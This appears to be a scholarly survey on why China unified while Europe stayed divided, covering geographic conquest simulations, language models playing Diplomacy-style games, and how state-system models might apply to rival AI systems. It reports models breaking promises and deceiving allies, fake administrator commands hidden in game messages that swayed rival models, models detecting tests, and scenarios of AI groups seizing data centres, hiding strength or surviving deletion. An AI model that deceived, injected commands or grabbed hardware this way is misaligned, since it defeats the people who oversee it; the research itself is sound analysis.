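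Estimates of how long China was unified vary. For the years from 221 BCE to 1911, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, give 1,142 years of unity, or 54 percent. Ko and colleagues give 1,418, or 67 percent, and Levine and Modica's figure was 72 percent. Even the lowest estimate leaves a large difference between China and Europe, where no state since Rome has held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades.

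### Coasts and mountains

Jared Diamond made the geographical explanation famous in 1997. He argued that mountains and an indented coastline split Europe into separate regions, while China has a smooth coast, no large islands nearby, and two long rivers that link its heartland. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is much more mountainous than Europe. More than 33 percent of China proper lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

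Komlos and Artzrouni (1996), in *The Formation of the European State System*, had already simulated a version of the idea for Europe between 500 and 1800. States in their model need military force to annex and defend territory, and a state's wars are harder to win farther from its center of power. Seas and mountains make a border easier to defend. For example, a state of 10 by 10 squares has 40 border sides to guard. If the sea borders three of its four edges, it guards only 10 sides and can put four times as much force on each.

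Bennett reports that large states formed and stabilized quickly in the western half of the simulated map, behind the Mediterranean, the English Channel and the North Sea, while many smaller states fought for longer in the eastern plains. Komlos and Artzrouni claim to reproduce only the basic features of the European system, and the match is loose. Italy has the sea on three sides and the Alps on the fourth, but it stayed divided until the nineteenth century, while Poland-Lithuania became one of Europe's largest states on the eastern plains. The simulated states also can't collapse from within. Komlos and Artzrouni didn't simulate China, so they couldn't test whether coasts and mountains explain why Europe stayed divided while China united.

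### The fractured-land model

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues simulated both ends of Eurasia on one map with the same rules. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk. China proper takes up 1,415 of them and western Europe 1,285. Each hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and a run covers 500 five-year periods, ending in 1500 CE.

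Each hexagon has an obstacle score, which rises with rugged terrain and with extreme heat or cold. It also has a productivity, based on the calories that its best cereal could yield. In 1000 BCE, only land with river-deposited soil is productive. Productivity then grows until every hexagon reaches its full yield in 1500. Each period works as follows:

1. A border conflict breaks out in a hexagon with a probability proportional to its productivity. The richest hexagon has one every period. Its opponent is a neighboring hexagon, more likely a productive one.
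2. If the two hexagons belong to different states, the states go to war. Each fights with the combined productivity of all its land, which it has to divide if it is in several wars.
3. The winner takes the one hexagon at stake from the loser.
4. Hexagons on a state's border may secede. If war or secession cuts a state in two, the pieces become separate states.

State i defeats state j with probability

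Y<sub>i</sub> / [(Y<sub>i</sub> + Y<sub>j</sub>) × (1 + g)],

where Y is a state's total productivity and g is the higher of the two hexagons' obstacle scores. On flat, temperate land g is 0. In a hexagon at the 90th percentile of ruggedness, it is 2. Suppose a state with a productivity of 60 fights one with 20:

| Ground | Stronger state wins | Weaker state wins | Stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (g = 0) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
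| Rugged (g = 2) | 25% | 8% | 67% |

In both rows, the stronger state is three times as likely to win. Mountains in this model therefore slow conquest without favoring the weaker side. They help preserve several states mainly by giving each region time to unite, so the states that finally meet at the mountains are about equal in strength.

Conflicts across the sea are a tenth as likely as conflicts on land and can't span more than about 330 km. A state that gains a foothold overseas can also use only a third of its homeland's resources there. If a state with resources of 60 takes a coastal hexagon worth 1 from an island state with 20, its three-to-one advantage almost disappears, because it fights from that foothold with about 21 against the islanders' 19.

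A border hexagon's chance of seceding is its obstacle score times the number of border hexagons in its state, times a small constant. Doubling the length of a state's border therefore roughly quadruples the number of hexagons it loses, because twice as many can secede and each is twice as likely to. By the modelers' estimate, a state that ruled all of western Europe would lose about 90 hexagons every 250 years, or 7 percent of its land, while one that ruled China would lose about 22, or less than 2 percent.

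### How often and how fast each region unites

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the model 30 times and measured unification with a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region. The index equals 1 if one state holds the whole region and 0.2 if five states hold equal parts.

China's average index passed 0.5 after about 300 periods, or around 500 CE. That is the value it would have if one state held 70 percent of the land. By 1500 it was close to 1, its maximum, so nearly every run must have ended with one state holding almost all of China. Europe's average was only about 0.2 in 1500, so the largest European state can't have held more than about 45 percent of the region on average. The typical outcome there was several medium-sized states surrounded by small ones.

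Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BCE, about 700 years before the simulated China was half united by this measure. The modelers reply that much of southern China was still outside the empire's real control then, and that Yunnan came under Chinese rule only in 1276. This reply is fair if the aim is to explain control of the whole region, but the model remains a poor guide to the speed of Qin's conquest.

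The simulated starting points of unification don't quite match Qin's either. In the basic version, every state that united China started in one of three plains: the Central Plain in the north, the Jianghan Plain on the middle Yangtze, or the Yangtze delta. Qin came from the Guanzhong Plain in the northwest, which produced unifiers only after the modelers added the steppe and the region's easily worked loess soil to the model.

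### Removing the obstacles

To find the cause of the difference, they changed the map and ran it another 30 times for each change.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Heat and cold are no obstacle | China still unites first, but Europe becomes more united by 1500 |
| Every hexagon has the same productivity | Almost the same as the basic version |
| No obstacles on land or at sea | Europe also unites, a few centuries after China |
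| Equal productivity and no obstacles | Both regions unite at a similar pace |

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also simulate both regions without topographical obstacles. China still unites earlier, but an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquers the west, so in this model the obstacles keep Europe divided. The researchers conclude from China's earlier unification that topography is sufficient but not necessary to explain the contrast. That is true of the timing, but not of Europe's lasting division. Productive land in northern China also contributes to China's lead, but removing that advantage changes little as long as the obstacles remain.

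The location of the obstacles seems to matter more than their number, which answers Hoffman's objection. Europe's mountains separate Spain and Italy from France and protect the middle of the continent, while China's are mostly in the south and west, away from the large northern plain. A state that unites that plain is already stronger than any region that could resist it. A more direct test would shuffle the positions of the rugged hexagons within each region while keeping their number the same.

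The experiment without obstacles does not test barriers to conquest alone. The chance of secession depends on the obstacle score, so setting every score to zero also ends secession. Europe might have united because conquest became easier, because no province could secede, or both. Giving provinces on flat land a small chance of seceding could separate the two effects.

Mountains only slow conquest, but two further experiments suggest that Europe would not have united even if the runs had continued past 1500. The first started from the map of 250 CE, with Rome dominant in Europe and China split into three kingdoms, and allowed states to collapse at random. Europe became less united over time, and no state restored the Roman Empire if it collapsed, whereas China reunited after every collapse. The second started with China in seven pieces and a state the size of Charlemagne's empire holding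 much of Europe, yet China still ended up more united.

The result also depends less on how states choose targets than that of the 2013 empire model by Turchin and colleagues, whose fit fell sharply when states looked for weak neighbors to attack. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues let each state attack wherever it expected the largest gain, China still united faster than Europe. Adding the steppe, which is central to Turchin's account, sped up China's unification only slightly.

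### Threats from one side or several

Ko and colleagues attribute the contrast to different outside threats. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where mounted nomads could raid and retreat into the steppe. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south, and Magyars and others from the east.

Their formal model represents a region as a line, with a threat at one end or both. A state chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to keep. The army is strongest at the capital and weakens with distance, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. If too much of the population is unprotected, there is a revolt. The model compares one empire with two equal states to determine which could afford to defend the region. It doesn't simulate how states form.

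Suppose the whole region yields 100 units of revenue, an army of strength M costs M²/100, and an army loses 60 units of strength when it fights at a distance of half the region's length from its capital. For simplicity, the two states don't arm against each other.

| Threat | One empire | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 60 at both ends | Needs strength 120, which costs 144 of its 100 | Each needs 60, which costs 36 of its 50 |
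| 80 at one end | Needs 80, which costs 64 of its 100 | The frontier state needs 80, which costs 64 of its 50 |

An empire threatened at both ends has to defend two distant frontiers from a capital in the middle, and it goes bankrupt. Two states in the same region can each put a capital near one frontier and survive. An empire facing a single large threat moves its capital to that frontier and pays for the army with revenue from the whole region. A separate frontier state can't afford the same army, because the state behind it keeps half the revenue.

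Two states have an advantage over one empire only when transport is poor. If the empire's army lost only 20 units of strength on the way, it could meet both threats with a strength of 80 and have 36 units of revenue left, more than the two states would have together.

An empire could also station an army of 60 at each end, for a total of 72. Ko and colleagues rule this out because a regional army as strong as the central one could break away. This assumption plausibly describes Rome, but without it an empire would do as well as two states. The frontier state's bankruptcy similarly depends on the interior state's refusal to help. If the interior state paid for part of the frontier state's army, as states in Niou and Ordeshook's model can do for one another, both could survive.

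The evidence comes from records of nomadic attacks on China over about 2,000 years. Each additional attack was associated with a chance of unity about one percentage point lower in the same decade but 6 to 8 points higher in the long run. The long-run association is sizable, since there were 2.5 attacks per decade on average. However, periods of unity and division often lasted for many decades, so the 203 decades in the analysis contain far fewer than 203 independent cases.

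The location of China's capitals also fits the theory. Either Changan or Beijing, both near the northern frontier, was the capital for 84 percent of the years when China was unified. Under the Han dynasty, the region around Changan had only about 4 percent of the population.

The European half of the theory has weaker support. Counts of European states exist only for each century, so Ko and colleagues couldn't repeat the analysis. They rely instead on the histories of Rome and of Charlemagne's successors, who struggled with attacks from several directions. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explain why the number of states kept rising even as outside threats to Europe receded after the eleventh century. They suggest that the earlier division allowed independent cities and a powerful Church to develop, which then kept Europe divided.

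This theory also qualifies Levine and Modica's finding that strong outsiders prevent hegemony. For most of its history, China had dangerous neighbors and was united, which makes sense if an outside threat from one direction pushes states to unite.

### Rome, the Church and alliances

Armies have crossed every major barrier in Europe, and Rome ruled on both sides of the Alps for centuries. The fractured-land model allows such crossings, because a third of wars in very rugged hexagons still end in conquest, but its basic version never produces a Roman Empire. Neither making the land around the Mediterranean more productive nor giving Rome a military advantage was enough to produce one. With both changes, Mediterranean empires appeared but didn't regularly extend beyond the Alps. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that Rome depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. That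 may be right, but explaining Europe's one great empire would be a harder test of the model than treating it as an exception.

Hui objected to the idea that geography destined China for unity, arguing that China might have stayed divided. The modelers reply that wars in their simulation are random, so different states win in different runs. This answers only part of the objection, because although chance decides who unites China and when, China ends up united in nearly every run.

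Other scholars give more weight to culture and institutions. Hoffman argues that the Catholic Church stopped the Holy Roman emperors from dominating Europe, and historians of China point to the examinations that tied local elites to the imperial government. The fractured-land model leaves out culture and institutions, so its results show that geography could produce the contrast without them, but not that geography was the main cause in history. If Ko and colleagues are right, institutions preserved a difference that something else had started. They argue that the popes could become a rival to kings only because no strong empire existed at the time, and that Chinese governments needed long periods of unity to perfect the examinations.

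Farmland is also an incomplete measure of a state's strength. According to Ko and colleagues' figures, in 1780 the Dutch Republic raised 228 grams of silver per person in taxes, France 78 and China 9. England's total revenue was 59 percent of China's, with a small fraction of the population. A model that counts only crops underrates small trading states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, which could pay for armies far larger than their land would support.

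States in the fractured-land model can't form alliances either, because strategic behavior would have made the simulations too slow to run. The modelers expect that alliances would strengthen their result, because Europe's similar-sized states could ally against the strongest one, while China's weaker states would have had little choice but to join the northern power. This is plausible but uncertain for Europe, since defensive alliances in Cederman's early simulations made it more likely that one state would take over.

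### Whether the answer came first

Anyone who builds such a model already knows that China united and Europe didn't, and can adjust the rules until the simulation produces that result. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reduced this risk by taking several numbers from outside sources. The effect of terrain comes from Trevor Dupuy's statistics on past battles, in which bad ground roughly doubles a defender's strength. The frequency of sea wars comes from the share of battles listed on Wikipedia that were fought at sea. They chose the rate of secession with Europe in mind, but kept it low so it wouldn't be the main cause of Europe's division. China also united faster when they replaced the data on crops, soil and temperature with other datasets.

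The model did badly when the same rules were applied to regions they had not been chosen to fit. In sub-Saharan Africa, it produced several large states that never existed. In the Americas, it placed empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and the Andes.

The modelers traced these errors to their crop data, which overstate African harvests and treat maize as available throughout the Americas from the start, although it spread slowly. They corrected the African harvests, kept African states from conquering anything for the first 750 years, and added the real spread of maize and the use of guano as fertilizer in Peru. The simulated maps then looked much more realistic. These corrections are historically reasonable, but the modelers made them after seeing the errors, so the improved maps are weak evidence for the model's rules.

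### Other ways to draw the same map

Weese (2016) computed borders for Europe with an optimization method and standard political-economy theory. The results roughly match the historical map, with Northern Ireland generally joined to England and northern Italy separate from southern Italy. As with the empire models, we can't tell from a good match with the map which mechanism produced the historical borders.

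*War Did Make States* examines European territorial change from 1490 to 1790 and finds that warfare was strongly linked to the expansion of the great powers. But it finds little support for a purely "Darwinian" process in which states grow only by conquering and absorbing others. That is the only way states can grow in the fractured-land model, yet the ruler who came closest to uniting Europe after Rome, the sixteenth-century emperor Charles V, got most of his lands through inheritance and his ancestors' marriages.

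In *A Linear Model of Geopolitics*, Li and Zhang (2026) argue that it is hard to draw general conclusions from simulated borders, including those in the fractured-land model, because the outcome depends on the chosen map or algorithm. In their model, places along a line form states by agreement. A larger state gives its members more trade without border costs but is more expensive to govern. They prove that there is only one equilibrium set of borders, and their equations imply that the state at the center of the line shrinks when foreign trade becomes cheaper. To make the proof possible, they left out the mountains, coasts and plains that distinguish Europe from China.

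## Simulated states played by people and by language models, 1998 to 2026

The simulations so far either leave out alliances or reduce them to fixed rules. Real alliances also depend on promises and suspicion, which Qin exploited when it used a rumor to break up a coalition. Researchers have therefore let players who can reason and negotiate control the simulated states. The first players were people, and more recent ones are large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The modeler still sets the map and the rules of combat, but the players decide when to keep their promises.

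### Seven people on the Internet

Games with human players used to be slow. In the Inter-Nation Simulation of the 1960s, participants ran five or more countries in periods of 50 to 70 minutes each, according to *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023). Van Belle moved a seven-player simulation of power politics onto the Internet in the 1990s to collect enough games for statistics. He wanted to know whether the proofs by Wagner and by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose apply to people, who face more complexity and less certainty than the states in those proofs. Their work gave him four propositions about the number of actors, the distribution of power and stability, which he turned into five testable hypotheses. He measured stability by how many participants were left at the end.

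The number of actors and the distribution of power are hard to separate in such a game. Suppose conquest reduces seven equal players to three. If one player made all the conquests, the shares are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, and the leader can conquer the others. If the conquests were spread out, the shares might be 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, and any two players can stop the third. Both systems have three actors, but only the second is stable by Wagner's reasoning. Van Belle got clear statistical results from testing one factor at a time and a "modest surprise" from testing several together, so a count of survivors is a poor guide to the safest number of states.

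### Diplomacy as a state system

Most later experiments use the board game Diplomacy or a related game. *DipLLM* (2025) sets out the standard rules. Seven European powers compete for 34 supply centers on a map of 75 provinces, and each center supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centers and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 unclaimed. A power wins outright when it holds 18. Players negotiate in private, but their agreements are not binding, and they all submit their moves at the same time.

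Combat in Diplomacy uses no dice. A unit that attacks an equally strong defender fails, but if a second unit supports the attack and nobody interferes, the attack always succeeds. In terms of Hirshleifer's contest formula, combat is completely decisive and the defender wins ties. Two equal neighbors can hold each other off forever unless one of them persuades another power to support its attack. *Diplomacy and Game Theory*, an essay by a player, says that players can in practice win only by cooperating with rivals who also want to win.

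A conquered power never returns, so the number of powers can only fall. But the game ends when one power holds 18 centers, and up to six others may still share the remaining 16. An outright win is therefore closer to hegemony than to universal empire. Researchers studying consolidation in these games have to count the survivors as well as the wins.

In 2022 Meta entered Cicero, a program that combined a language model with strategic planning, in an online Diplomacy league of human players. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played several games, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). That paper examined whether Cicero succeeded because of its language or its strategy, and later researchers have read its answer as mainly strategy. Meta's Diplodocus, which played a version without messages, often did well with moves that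 experienced players avoid, such as building up Germany's navy early, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Modelers who base their rules on what experts usually do could miss such strategies.

### Language models in all seven seats

General-purpose language models were bad at Diplomacy until recently. When *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested them in a minimal single-player version, only three could win within 20 game years. A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) described software that lets almost any model play the full game. In the main test, one model played France and six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other powers. Each tested model played 20 games, which stopped at the end of game year 1925.

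France's score in the Diplomacy games was the number of years it survived plus the number of centers it held, with a bonus for an early win. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged about 41 points. France would average 41 if it survived every game with 16 centers and never won, or if it won half its games in game year 1920 and finished the rest with nine centers. The score also leaves out how many of the other six powers survived, so although it can be used to rank the models, it doesn't measure how far the system consolidated.

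Duffy and colleagues' results on promises are more useful. They used another language model as the judge and found that four models broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises. The models kept promises to stay neutral most often, breaking 10 to 30 percent of them, but broke 66 to 76 percent of promises to support another power's units. Some of these failures may have been mistakes, since the judge counted inaction as a broken promise and the game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of orders. Either way, an ally in these games couldn't rely on promised support, whereas a state in EARTH that joins a side always fights for it.

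As a model's territory grew, it also came to see the other powers as enemies, and their attitudes toward it usually worsened too. Nobody programmed this reaction, which could help a balance of power form. Alliances may also have slowed the strongest player. o3 led the model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take land from its friends.

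Language gives players a means of attack absent from the older models. In one experiment, Turkey tried to win over powers that all considered it an enemy. Fake administrator commands hidden in its messages improved a rival's attitude 31 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for ordinary lies. Mistral-Small, a small model, played every target, so other models may be harder to fool.

The online publication Every had seven models play against one another. Its newsletter, in the text on ElevenReader, mentions dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat. These accounts show how differently models can play, but not how often any outcome occurs.

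### The Warring States again

The most detailed recent experiment concerns Qin's rise. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) reports 61 games of a Diplomacy variant set in China between 475 and 221 BC. Separate instances of Claude Opus 4.6 played the seven states. A state won by holding 14 of the 27 supply centers, or the most after 20 rounds.

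| State | Centers at the start | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 2 | 18 |
| Qi | 3 | 10 |
| Chu | 4 | 9 |
| Qin | 3 | 7 |
| Zhao | 3 | 4 |
| Wei | 2 | 2 |
| Han | 2 | 0 |
| Draw | – | 11 |

The 11 games with ordinary instructions averaged 19.6 rounds, so at least seven must have lasted the full 20. The winner of such a game often just had the most centers when time ran out, so most of these wins probably weren't conquests. Small states were still in danger. Han survived to the end in only 16 of the 41 games for which Chan reports its fate.

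Han's diplomacy was peaceful and mostly honest. Between 76 and 91 percent of its messages proposed peace or an alliance, and it kept at least 96 percent of its peace promises. Han was far more reliable than the players Duffy and colleagues observed, although peace is one of the easier promises for a weak state to keep. About 70 percent of all pairs of states formed cooperative ties.

Chan's main experiment changed only Han's instructions. In some games, Han had to interpret Tarot cards or a passage from the I-Ching, a Chinese book of divination, before moving. The full I-Ching treatment also included an I-Ching reflection between games. Yan won seven of the 11 ordinary games. Qin won five of the ten games with Tarot and none of the ten with the full I-Ching treatment. The board froze in 11 of the 20 games that used only one part of the I-Ching treatment, and in none of the 21 that used both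 parts or neither.

The 61 games are closer to six histories than to 61 independent runs, because the players carried memories from one game to the next and each set of instructions had only one continuous series of games. They are weak evidence that a few odd sentences given to the weakest state can determine who dominates China. When Chan ran four separate series with the same I-Ching instructions, the share of games in which Chu broke into Qin's homeland ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The length of the players' memory explained this variation better than the instructions did.

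The program ended any game in which no center changed hands for three rounds, so a "frozen" board is only limited evidence of lasting stability. Cederman's simulated worlds could stay quiet for much longer and then return to war.

### Whether a third player makes war likelier

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave players only two moves, attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Four models each played 20 games against copies of themselves in every setting, for a total of 320 games.

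| Setting | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

For three of the models, fighting became more common with a third player mainly because there was one more possible aggressor. These models fought in 52 of their 60 two-player games, as expected if each player independently had a 63 percent chance of attacking. At that rate, three players would fight in about 57 of 60 games, and the models fought in 59. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Waltz's view that two great powers are safer than several.

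Anthropic's Sonnet, by contrast, had no wars in 20 two-player games but six in 20 three-player games, so it seems to have become more willing to attack. Neither result shows whether three powers are more likely than two to end up under one ruler, because the game stops at the first attack, before anyone conquers anything.

### What alliances are worth to one player

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a simplified four-player version of the conquest game Risk. Each player's secret goal is to hold two of the map's four regions, so a winner needs on average only five of the 12 territories. They ran more than 1,100 games, including 82 in which one person faced three language models.

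People won 41.5 percent of their games. A mix of models won 22 percent from the same starting positions, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent. People kept 65 percent of their agreements and the mixed models kept 70 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then changed the instructions for one player at a time.

| Change to one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
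| None | 22.2% |
| Can't negotiate | 12.3% |
| Asked to deal with only one partner | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more military support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

The silenced player did badly while its rivals could still talk to one another, so its results show that being left out of alliances hurts a player. They don't show whether a world without diplomacy would consolidate sooner. The benefit of deception also depends on what rivals do. Only one of the four players can win, so if all of them became equally deceptive, their average win rate could not exceed 25 percent. Expert Diplomacy players interviewed for *AI Finds A Way* add that lies work only if they are rare, because each one makes the victim less trusting.

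### Players who know the history or the theory

A language model's training data includes accounts of many of the wars it simulates. In WarAgent, the first system of its kind, Hua and colleagues had models govern the countries of the two world wars and the Warring States. Each country has a profile covering its leadership, military, resources, history, key policies and public morale. The project focuses on what starts wars, and a model that identifies the setting as Europe in 1914 may repeat accounts from its training data. Removing the names would help only if the rest of the profile didn't identify the country. Chan's results are somewhat reassuring, since Qin won only seven of 61 games although the training data surely included its actual victory.

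A bigger problem may be that the models had already learned the theory. When Chupilkin's game had a known length of ten rounds, Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction, the textbook argument that nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. The resulting wars may show only that the models had learned this argument, so they are weak evidence that the argument describes how independent states behave.

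One way to prevent players from reciting history is to invent a world, but the results can still depend heavily on the designer's rules, as in the hexagon models. *Age of LLM* (2026) gave language models little more than the rules of an unfamiliar two-player game. Over 54 matches, a rush to nuclear weapons was the dominant strategy, conquest by ordinary armies was rare, and a peace offer succeeded only once. The study attributes much of this pattern to a rule that made launches secret and simultaneous.

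(A large related literature, including *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), studies how models act in a crisis rather than which states survive.)

### Passive players and identical players

Language models tend to play defensively unless told otherwise. Han held its position in 44 percent of its orders in Chan's ordinary games, and Mistral-Small did so in 59 percent in Diplomacy. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) also found that untrained models often became defensive and uncooperative against strong opponents. A simulated system could therefore stay divided because the models play defensively, even if the map and the balance of forces favor conquest.

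A more aggressive prompt can remove much of this caution. Duffy and colleagues told the models that holding still meant losing and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds fell to 24 percent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games, up from three of ten, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the prompt made no difference. If a few lines of text can change the result this much, an estimate of how often a system persists needs to cover many prompts, just as a study of a conquest model needs to cover many parameter values.

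A simulation that uses copies of one model for every state also hides how much models differ. In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-5 fought in 96 percent of its games across all settings and Sonnet in 33 percent, a wider gap than that between the most peaceful and most warlike settings. More games with the same four models would make those figures more precise but would do little to predict how a fifth model would behave. Sonnet's record against its own copies doesn't show that it could stay at peace with GPT-5, since one attack is enough to start a war. It is also an open question whether copies count as separate actors.

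## Which assumptions fail for fast, copyable AI systems

In those games, a language model played whichever state the designer assigned it. Nobody could start extra copies during a war or move a model onto a rival's computers, though people can do both outside a game.

If several advanced AI systems, or groups of them, pursued separate aims with no authority above them, they would form a state system in the sense used so far, even if none of them governed land. No AI systems are in that position now, because companies own them and governments can shut down the buildings they run in. Applying the conquest models to such systems requires checking the assumptions that fit kingdoms better than software.

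### Copies, owners and drifting aims

Most of the models begin with a fixed list of actors, each with one set of aims. Cederman loosened this assumption by letting nations form across borders, and three of his seven states then disappeared.

AI systems are harder to count than states. If a thousand companies each run a copy of one model for their own purposes, the copies could count as one actor because they share an origin, a thousand because they have different owners, or some unknown number based on their aims. A thousand small actors would resemble the start of a Geosim run, whereas a single actor would already be a universal empire.

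*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives reasons to expect large groups of copied emulations that act together. Emulations are programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

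An owner could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. An emulation that cared only about its group's aims would not resist deletion, unlike one that cared mainly about its own survival. If emulations compete for rented hardware, their wages fall to the cost of running them, and even a modest productivity advantage lets groups of self-sacrificing emulations, which Shulman calls superorganisms, outbid the others.

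Copies with different experiences may develop different aims. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it from the same saved state. This keeps the aims uniform but discards whatever the copy learned, unless someone saves a new state and tests its loyalties again. A group that has to adapt quickly to a rival may therefore have to accept some divergence in its copies' aims. If the resets work, a system of AI rivals would have fewer and more cohesive members than a system of states. If they don't, new actors could keep appearing and slow consolidation.

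### Growth without land

In Cederman's simulation, states grow one province at a time and collect little revenue from remote provinces. When he extended the capitals' reach, most of the states disappeared.

An AI group could profit from conquest even faster. It would have no population to raise or pacify, so it could fill a data center with copies as soon as it had bought or seized the building and transferred the files. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Faster gains point toward consolidation, since the group could soon use what it gained from one victory to win the next.

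But copying also helps losers survive. A Geosim state that loses its last province is gone, but an AI system that loses its last data center may still exist as a file on someone else's machine. It would be powerless, though it could return if an ally lent it hardware. One system could therefore achieve hegemony without eliminating its rivals.

### Merging by agreement

In most of the conquest models, a state can disappear only through defeat or collapse, although McDonald and Galambos modeled states that merge for protection. Real governments rarely merge, partly because neither government can be sure what the other will do afterward.

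Shulman describes how superorganisms might get around this problem. Suppose copies of one emulation govern one country, and copies of another govern its rival. The two countries could form joint teams to inspect for treaty violations, and each member could raise the alarm independently. A team would be allowed to send only short, public messages, to rule out codes, and it would regularly return to a saved state so that it couldn't take military secrets home. More countries could join until the whole world had what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single scheme of governance strong enough to control competition among its members.

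Nobody has built such a team of inspectors, and the first step looks the hardest because the inspectors have to run on somebody's hardware, and whoever controls it might alter them. Shulman suggests enclosing the team in an open-source program that prevents tampering, but that program needs trustworthy hardware too.

In Wagner's game, distrust between the two strongest states protects the third, so weaker rivals might be less safe if rivals could overcome their distrust. An agreement among all three could protect the weakest instead, but if it created an authority above them, they would no longer be a state system.

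### Distance and time

The conquest models usually weaken force with distance or let states fight only their neighbors. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues removed the obstacles from their map, both Europe and China united. Axelrod and Minta Gómez, however, got opposite results when they let every actor reach every other.

Distance does not weaken an attack on software, so a leading AI system might escape the limits on distant conquest that real empires faced. But its opponents could also help one another from anywhere. In the earlier hexagon example, help of this kind raised the share of the map that a conqueror needed from 19 percent to more than half.

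Distance still matters for the equipment, because data centers have fixed locations and a government can cut off their electricity. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. These two governments could therefore physically reach most of the hardware that rival AI systems would need.

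A coalition also has to form in time. In EARTH, a target could look for allies before any fighting, and Duffy's version with simultaneous wars overturned some of EARTH's results. The effect of speed is easier to see in Wagner's game. Suppose A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25. A is absorbing C's resources unopposed, and B needs five days to turn its forces against A. If A absorbs one unit a day, it has 45 when B is ready, and B and C can still stop it with their combined 55. If A absorbs three units a day, it has 55 by then, and B and C can't stop it with the 45 they have left.

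Fast AI systems endanger a balance only if attack speeds up more than the response does. This could happen if software carried out the seizure while people still had to approve the alliance. Making everything ten times faster would change nothing, because B would then need only half a day.

Software attacks may also avoid the usual disadvantage of fighting on several fronts. In the model by Johnson and colleagues, a state divides its resources among its wars. But an attacker can use the same flaw in a widely used program against everyone who runs it, one victim after another, until someone repairs the flaw.

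### What rivals know about each other

In EARTH, state systems were less likely to last when states misjudged strength. AI rivals might judge one another's strength more accurately than governments do, because a copy of a program should behave in a test much as the original would, unless the copy can detect that it is being tested.

They would also have reasons to hide their strength. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Even full knowledge of each other's strength might not end an arms race. Michelle Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, model two parties that can settle a dispute peacefully but can't sign binding contracts on arms. Each still has to arm, because the stronger party gets a larger share of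 the settlement.

Better information can also speed up conquest. When Madge and colleagues let states look for weak targets in Turchin's empire model, large polities spread over nearly all the available land. Inspection would probably make rivals of similar strength safer but put weak ones in more danger.

### Losses that copies can replace

Heavy war losses made state systems in EARTH more likely to last. An AI group can restore deleted copies from a backup, so its main loss in a war is hardware.

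Under the earlier condition for a profitable attack, r(1 − c)L > cA, with a war cost (c) of 0.1 and reparations (r) of 0.2, the losing side needed at least 56 percent of the attacker's power to be worth attacking. If the winner takes all the surviving hardware, r is 1 and the minimum falls to 11 percent, so even small rivals become targets. But if the losers can wreck 90 percent of their remaining hardware before surrendering, r falls to 0.1 and the minimum rises to 111 percent, so even a sure victory over a weaker rival is unprofitable. AI rivals might therefore protect themselves by making their chips easy to destroy.

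In Shulman's more extreme example, a first strike would wipe out the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. People would see this as a disaster, while a superorganism might accept it and rebuild with new copies.

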